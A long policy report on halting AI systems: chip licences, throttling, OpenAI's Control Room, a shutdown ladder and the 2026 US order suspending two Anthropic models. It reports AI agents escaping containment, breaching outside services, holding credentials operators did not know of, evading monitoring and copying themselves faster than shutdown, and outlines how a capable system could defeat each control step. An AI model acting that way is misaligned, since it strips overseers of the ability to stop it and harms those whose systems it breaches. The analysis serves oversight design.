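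For emergencies, a renewal rule that needs nearly everyone's signature is better than one that needs few. The 4-of-5 rule is the most attractive because two refusals can stop the chip quickly, while one absent signatory doesn't block renewal. The 5-of-5 rule is five minutes faster but impractical with short licences, because one-hour licences would lapse more than twice a day if nobody retried missed signatures.

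Another apparent advantage of lapsing licences, that chips stop if signatories do nothing, would not help in an emergency. Nobody can personally consider thousands of signatures a second, so with short licences each signatory would have to run a server that signs automatically. A signatory who hesitates would leave the server on, and the chips would keep running just as they would if shutdown required an active command. Signatories could decide on each renewal themselves only if the licences were long, and long licences lapse too slowly for an emergency.

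One remedy is to make each signatory's server stop unless a person confirms once a day that it should continue. That would restore the safe default, but with a delay of up to a day. A missed confirmation would also count as a refusal.

Under the 4-of-5 rule, two refusals can also block a restart indefinitely, whereas the two-stage rule would have ended the halt after 24 hours unless it was confirmed. An embedded off-switch cannot enforce that time limit by itself, because it counts operations and does not record how long it has been stopped. A flexHEG device might be able to, because Petrie and Aarne's design goals include accurate timekeeping and rules that the parties can update. It could, for example, accept three signatures instead of four once a halt had lasted a day.

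### Slowing the chip first

A milder first step is to slow the chip while the approvers decide. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, which four Princeton researchers published in July 2026, proposes doing this by restricting the chip's memory. AI chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so this slows a language model without changing the circuits that do the arithmetic.

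The researchers tested ten candidate controls in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 and chose four. The most effective ones slow different stages of a model's work. Cutting the usable part of the L2 cache, a fast shared memory, to one-eighth slowed the reading of a prompt by 80% but the writing of an answer by only 3%. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed writing by 80% and reading by 3%. A halt order would therefore need to use both controls.

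The controls change level in one clock cycle, and the slowdown then takes between 5,000 and 80,000 cycles to settle. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds, not the 50 milliseconds printed in the paper. Most of the six non-AI programs in the tests slowed far less than the language model did, so a throttled chip could continue some of its other work.

Slowing a chip by 80% makes its computations take five times as long. If the harm depends on how fast the chip computes, throttling at the start would stretch the 24-minute deadline to two hours. Three of the five approvers would then almost always sign in time, compared with 84% of the time at full speed. Even if each approver had a one-in-five chance of never being convinced, the chance of getting three signatures in time would rise from 61% to 94%. One approver could be allowed to throttle the chip, with three signatures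 needed for a full halt.

However, some harms need very little computing. An agent that has stolen a password can send it to an accomplice almost as easily from a slow chip as from a fast one. The proposal also leaves the design of the trigger to other researchers. If the trigger is a message from outside, the chip's holder can block it like any other active command.

Combining throttling with a licence avoids that weakness. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that drop to reduced capacity when a licence expires, and Ansari cites a RAND proposal in which they drop to 1% of normal performance. Throttling would only modestly reduce the work honest users lose in an outage. If a chip with a one-hour licence dropped to 20% of its normal speed when the licence expired, it would lose an average of 4.4 hours of work in a six-hour outage, compared with 5.5 if it stopped completely. But a hospital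 could use the remaining capacity for its most urgent tasks.

### The objections from Nvidia and from importing countries

In a company blog post in August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw in the chip, help hackers and hostile actors, and damage trust in American technology.

Supporters of hardware controls answer that good design can limit the danger. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes splitting the signing key among independent parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Petrie and Aarne want the flexHEG design to be open source so that outsiders can check it for hidden means of control.

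A hacker who steals the key to an active kill switch can turn off other people's chips, whereas a stolen licensing key only lets the hacker keep chips running without permission. To cause a wrongful halt, the hacker would have to disable the licensing service for longer than the licences last, which under a 3-of-5 rule means disabling three signatories.

Reber's point about permanence is harder to answer. The public keys in an embedded off-switch are part of the silicon, so nobody can replace them after the chip leaves the factory. Control over every chip in a batch is permanently lost if the matching private key leaks, and those chips can never run again if all copies of the key are destroyed. Keeping backups in several places protects against losing the key but creates more places it could be stolen from.

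Chip sellers already use restrictions that they can lift with a signed permission. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock processor features, and Petrie notes that Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. But neither example required customers to trust a foreign government to keep renewing a licence for all their computing.

Ansari's geopolitical objection rests on that dependence, because a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would have the power to withhold licences. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of international AI controls often take as a model, works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Using the leverage may also weaken it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study of export controls which found that overly strict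 rules can speed up a rival's own chip industry.

The usual reply is to share the authority by requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve licences. If all of them must approve, the government that importers feared still has a veto. A majority rule removes that veto, but it protects an importing country only if the governments in the majority are independent of one another. Importers would be safest from coercion if any one government's signature were enough to run their chips, but then a single government could keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of all the others.

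### The US Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is mainly about smuggling. Its sponsors want to know whether advanced chips sold abroad end up in China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion.

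That duty is to verify where chips have gone and includes no power to disable them. A mechanism can be as simple as periodic audits at the customer's site. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the other options include company statements and signals that report a chip's location. The text quoted by Rehman also limits the duty to techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which would exclude embedded off-switches.

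The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements in March 2026, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account, if correct, concerns only tracking chips and does not address Nvidia's objection to disabling them.

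The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that his approval was the last one needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days.

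Location signals could later become part of a system for disabling chips. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove where it is. A manufacturer that already received signed location reports would have part of that system but would still need to add a way to stop the chip.

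## How fast a stop can be, with and without the operator's help

Chip licences that expire would need hardware that nobody has built. Halting AI compute today relies on software that an AI company runs on its own machines or, if the company cannot or will not act, on someone else cutting off the data centre. OpenAI can stop one of its own research jobs in seconds. The US government has no quick and lawful way to cut the power to a data centre whose operator refuses to help, and requiring fewer approvals would solve only part of that problem.

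### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a broader account of the company's safeguards published on 18 November 2026, gives the same limit.

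*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When it finds a problem, it either alerts staff or pauses the job automatically, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI hopes to make halts instant.

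Control Room therefore works much like a lapsing licence that lasts 35 seconds at most. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every job it covers loses permission to run until it returns. A model that disabled Control Room to escape a halt would halt itself. Outages would also stop jobs. By the formula for lapsing licences, each job would lose almost the full six hours in a six-hour outage.

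OpenAI can accept that risk because an outage stops only its own research. The models that customers use run on a different system with its own emergency controls. If a national authority ran a similar service for every data centre, an outage would also stop hospitals and businesses.

The 35 seconds cover only the time to carry out an order, not the time the monitoring system or an employee takes to decide to give it. An ordinary program that the model had already started might keep running after the stop, and Control Room cannot reach a copy of the model on machines outside OpenAI's control.

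### The failure of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI after an internal research model contacted a service outside its restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

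The total delay was up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this alert, the manual stop came about two hours late.

Waiting for even a slow panel of approvers would have delayed the halt less than the broken mechanism did. Suppose the five approvers from the earlier calculation had received a request when someone acknowledged the alert, and a working switch had then taken 35 seconds. On average, the halt would have come about 23 minutes after the escape with one signature required, 34 minutes with three, and 64 minutes with all five. Even with all five, that is more than an hour and a half sooner than the actual stop.

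Control Room's design protects against some failures of this kind, because jobs stop if Control Room itself fails. But a job keeps its permission if the monitoring system misses the problem and never sends a stop order. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring suggest such misses may be common.

OpenAI has since automated the decision to stop in one case. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops by itself if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An automatic trigger suits this case because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online. It is much harder to devise a yes-or-no test for whether a model is deceiving its overseers.

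### Who can order a halt at OpenAI, and who can lift it

The monitoring system can pause a job without anyone's approval. The safety, security and research teams make the 30-minute decision on the most serious alerts.

OpenAI has also halted whole classes of work. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 10 August it had halted some internal work on a new model over fears about the model's hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website that also mentions efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest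 models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI announced the next pause in late September, after the escape on the 20th. It covered training and testing of the company's most capable models, and any use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second pause in three months. On 23 October the company said training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

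Restarting took far longer than stopping. After the July intrusion, OpenAI went through its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. It prioritized jobs for safety and alignment research. In September, a restart required OpenAI to validate its fixes and carry out more simulated attacks. OpenAI would not resume training the model that had reached the outside service, and planned a fresh run in its place.

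Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The framework covers safeguards in general, so a restart may follow a different process. If leadership decides on restarts, the people who can lift a halt are also responsible for the revenue the paused models are meant to earn.

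Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises OpenAI's incident response plan. Employees, users or automated monitoring can flag a problem, and response teams then contain it and assess its cause and extent. The plan also standardises reports to outside bodies.

Part of the review of the July intrusion came from outside OpenAI. The company published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which links to an investigation of the same date by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Such a review can show that a halt came too late and put pressure on the company to act sooner next time.

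Within a company, it makes sense to let one employee or a program order a halt. A wrongful halt delays the company's own research, but it gives nobody power over another company or country. The greater danger is that the company puts off a justified halt because of the expense. OpenAI said that its security work after the July intrusion had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### When outsiders found out

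An approver outside the company cannot decide anything until someone reports the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechSpot, the authorities did not hear about it until September, between nine weeks and almost four months later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

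OpenAI took roughly four to eight weeks to publish its findings on the July intrusion, depending on when in July it happened. Fortune reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. News of the September escape was public within a week.

The nine-week Medicare delay includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it took to notify the government. Throughout that period, an Australian official with the power to halt OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to use it. The 42-minute difference between a one-signature rule and a unanimous one hardly matters by comparison. Outside approvers can help in an emergency only if they receive the alerts at about the same time as the company's own staff.

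### The six-step ladder

If a company does not stop its own system, others have to. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses from the most precise and cheapest to the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Action | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company that deployed the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
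| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the site's landlord | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
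| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computing abroad |

Control Room is a fast form of step 3, for models on OpenAI's own machines. The steps below it on the ladder already show signs of weakness. Colgan and colleagues point to tests in which agents may have been able to evade monitoring, and to agents that obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

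They expect a power cut-off to become relevant in four situations: the developer refuses to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer can't act because the system is running autonomously, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people don't agree in time that control has been lost. A capable AI system would try to bring about all four at once.

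The ladder therefore offers less protection than its number of steps suggests. Suppose each of the five steps after detection fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail in about 3% of cases. If the AI system can defeat every step at once in one case out of ten, the figure rises to about 13%. All five steps also share a weakness, since none can begin until someone detects a problem.

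### Forcing a data centre to shut down

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system for their scenario, running on hardware that the authorities can identify. Officials would probably try to follow the law in such a case, though they might ignore legal obstacles in a catastrophe. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly while following the law. It identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including trouble finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

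Finding the hardware is difficult because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades the available tools by readiness. It reports no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but gives its lowest grade to chips that verify their own location. Unless records of shipments and inspections exist before an emergency, finding the hardware could take longer than all the later steps combined.

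A utility can cut a data centre's grid connection, but backup power can keep the site running, as it did in Colgan and colleagues' two examples. The generators and batteries are inside the site, so someone there has to turn them off. Requiring five signatures instead of one would add an average of 42 minutes to the decision, or about 3% of the time the generators could run at a site with 24 hours of fuel.

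If private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, according to Colgan and colleagues. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal, but it would take time. It would also do more than disconnecting the site from the grid, because the operator has access to both the servers and the generators.

The court route requires four decisions in a row. An agency must conclude that the system is out of control, its lawyers must find legal grounds, a judge must grant the order, and the operator must obey. Suppose each decision takes 20 minutes on average, like the responses in the earlier model, although most courts are far slower. The four decisions then take 80 minutes on average, whereas four people who receive a request simultaneously take an average of 42 minutes to approve it unanimously. The chance of finishing within 24 minutes is 3%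 for the consecutive decisions and 24% for the simultaneous ones. If each party also has a one-in-five chance of never agreeing, the attempt fails 59% of the time, because nobody can replace a party that refuses.

Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Such an order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. This is close to the two-stage rule, since one person can act quickly and the order lapses by default. The government would still need legal grounds for the shutdown, which its lawyers would have to work out during the emergency unless they had prepared a case in advance.

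The legal obstacles also keep an official from cutting off a company for political reasons and calling it an emergency. A faster route would reduce failed halts, but it would also make wrongful ones easier unless the power came with a short time limit and a prompt review. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

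### Systems that can move

All of this assumes that the AI system stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues say in a footnote that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. A shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect it and issue the order. According to Axios, there is also no single plug to pull, because advanced systems run across many computers.

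A simple model shows how speed matters in this case. Suppose each running copy sets up another every r minutes on average, and the authorities stop each copy T minutes after it starts. Each copy then creates an average of T/r others before it stops. If T/r is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow even though the authorities eventually stop every one. If it is below 1, the copies die out.

Suppose an agent copies itself every 30 minutes, an alert and its acknowledgement take 18 minutes, as they did at OpenAI in September, and a working switch takes 35 seconds. With one signature required, T is about 23 minutes and the ratio is 0.75. The ratio rises to 0.92 with two signatures and 1.14 with three, so the outbreak shrinks if one or two signatures are required and grows if three are. This example favors the authorities, because it assumes that they detect every copy equally fast and that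 the switch reaches all of them.

If an agent needs a day to set up each new copy, the ratio stays below 0.05 even when all five approvers must sign, so the number of signatures makes almost no difference to whether the agent spreads. But if a shutdown takes two days because it needs a court order, the ratio is 2 and the agent spreads.

The appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists four kinds of emergency measure, two of which would lower this ratio. Finding the hardware that a rogue system is running on, for example through its internet address or by recognising text it wrote, shortens T. Making it harder for the system to spread lengthens r. Cloud providers, banks and online job platforms could check that their customers are real people, security teams could look for weaknesses before an AI system exploits them, and public campaigns could urge people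 not to cooperate with rogue systems. Most of these measures have to be in place before the emergency, but none of them requires turning off a data centre.

The remaining two measures are for cases in which the system has already spread or begun to do damage. The paper describes shutting down an AI system confined to data centres as relatively straightforward technically. It expresses much less confidence about stopping one that has spread to personal computers, and suggests research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons. These would harm a great many bystanders and, according to the paper, may well not work. The other measure is to build circuit breakers into stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. These would limit the damage even if nobody managed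 to stop the AI.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second group, it recommends investing immediately in resilience by reducing the number of places where an AI system could break in. In the model, an agent with T/r well above 1 would belong in the second group unless the authorities could stop many copies at once.

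### Where the time goes

The next table compares the routes. The 35 seconds, the 30 minutes and the events of 20 September come from OpenAI, and the estimate for persuading another company comes from ControlAI. The other entries are rough judgements, because nobody has tried to shut down an AI system by these routes.

| Route | Time to decide | Time to carry out | Likely main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
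| Automatic stop inside OpenAI | Almost none after detection | Up to 35 seconds, if it works | Detection |
| Stop ordered by OpenAI's staff | Up to 30 minutes after a serious alert | Up to 35 seconds; on 20 September the manual stop took 2.5 hours | Staff judgement, or a faulty switch |
| Request to another company | Hours, days or longer | Short, if that company controls the machines | Approval |
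| Court order to a data-centre operator | Probably days | Short, if the operator obeys | Approval and legal authority |
| Forced network disconnection | Unknown, because the legal powers are untested | As long as it takes to reach every carrier | Finding every connection |
| Grid disconnection | Unknown, because the legal authority is uncertain | Until the backup power runs out | Backup power |
| Shutdown of copies on personal computers | Unknown | Possibly never complete | Finding the copies |

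When the machines have already been found and the people who control them could turn them off quickly, approvals cause most of the delay. This happens when a developer has to persuade another company to act, or when a judge has to order an operator to shut down a known site. Delegated emergency authority could save hours or days in these cases.

Faster approval would save much less time elsewhere. In the Medicare case, it would have made no difference until the authorities learned of the breach. On 20 September, someone knew of the problem within 18 minutes, but the stop still took another two and a half hours. If a utility cuts power to a site with its own generators, the site can keep running until the fuel runs out, however quickly the approvers sign the order.

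## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to halt two AI models that the company wanted to keep running. The government did not need a judge or access to the machines. A cabinet member signed a letter, and within five hours the models were unavailable to the public worldwide. The letter halted the service for two named models rather than the chips, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

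### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models for cyber defence.

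Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

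The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said the government had begged the company for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that officials had set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat. Axios' source at the company said the call setting the deadline came at 1 pm Eastern time.

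The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening the software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The last answer came at about 9:58 pm, and the next request failed at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. The script confirmed that the public service had stopped but could not show whether anyone inside Anthropic was still running the models.

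Officials took roughly a day to decide after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic took most of an evening to carry out the order. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research job in 35 seconds, but that doesn't involve cutting off paying customers.

### How a licence requirement became a worldwide halt

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, quotes this central passage. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. Disobeying it carried criminal and civil penalties.

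US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The restriction therefore covered foreign nationals living in America, including those employed by Anthropic. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to establish each user's nationality. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

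Business customers made sorting users even harder. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that foreign employees could also reach the models indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and without public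 consultation, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains, and the government had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The Commerce Department did not need another body's approval to issue the letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the rules required none (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore block the export alone, though a licence to resume it would normally involve all four departments.

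The letter applied "until further notice", and under it Anthropic could apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the restriction. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what would persuade him to lift the controls and who would make that decision. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had bypassed an interagency and public notice process that the members understood the 2018 act to require.

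Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, took the other route and sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### A loosely worded order

Lawyers disagreed about what the letter restricted. Before its text was public, Rozenshtein distinguished three things that export controls on a model might cover, which would affect users very differently.

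| What the control covers | Who would lose access |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anthropic staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents |
| Dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users whose requests get past the safeguards |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users, and in practice everyone |

The broadest reading has the weakest legal support. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to describe as a "release" of technology, because merely having potential access to a technology does not count as one under the department's rules. Mayer Brown adds that three official advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export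 controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls do not cover it.

Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". An API lets other companies' software use a model. If he is right, the letter may not have legally required Anthropic to cut off its ordinary users.

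A company that receives an unclear order under threat of prosecution has good reason to read it broadly. Reading the order too narrowly could have exposed Anthropic's staff to criminal charges, while reading it too broadly meant losing customers and revenue. An official can therefore cause a much larger halt than the law allows, possibly without intending to. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for a complete shutdown. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the shutdown may have served a political purpose.

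The order's scope did not match the legal power behind it. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. On the first night, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, mocked the administration for wanting to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring the British from using America's best models (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

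### The government's grounds and Anthropic's reply

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Reuters account in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind that fear.

Other officials emphasised the jailbreak. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House lead on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

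Suspicion of Chinese access was reportedly another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), however, the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation it believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

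Anthropic replied that the jailbreak technique was narrow, had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models for flaws this small would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence.

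Later tests support much of this. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". If they are right, the shutdown did little to stop attackers from using the technique, because the other models stayed online.

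These tests do not address the broader concern about who might obtain Mythos. Anthropic had warned for months that the model was too dangerous for general release, and Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb's. Officials who believed him had reason to take a possible leak seriously.

They also had a motive to hurt the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The public evidence does not show which motive mattered more, so it is still unclear whether the order was a wrongful halt, meaning an abuse of power, or an overreaction to a real concern.

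### Who lost the models, and who kept one

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) called the shutdown "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Most users still had a substitute, though. Willison received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

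Switching models took work for businesses. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every tool that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including tools that listed the models under another name, and to check whether a replacement met their data rules and their promises to customers. A company whose software automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model could have been relying on Fable 5 without having chosen it.

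Rozenshtein warned that the order's bar on foreign nationals could exclude some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. The government exempted the company's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

Some early users kept access to a related model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and Dragos, two American companies, could still use it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the programme before the order, but later learned that it would not get access. Anthropic, a private company, was deciding case by case who could use a model with serious hacking abilities, and it was unclear how it chose.

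### The reaction abroad

Foreign politicians mostly talked about their countries' dependence on the United States rather than the jailbreak. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on particular models. Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire* reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected to building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted countries such as Canada, India and Australia to join an alliance to train their own models.

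Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that a lasting restriction would be bad for American technology companies, whose valuations depend on selling their best models worldwide.

Ansari had predicted that states would not accept a switch controlled by another country, and these reactions are the first good evidence for that prediction from a real halt. They are angry public statements, so they do not show how many customers later left. But the critics objected to the power itself, and a fully justified order would probably have provoked some of the same reaction. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else.

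### How the halt ended

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Under the terms of Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

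Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

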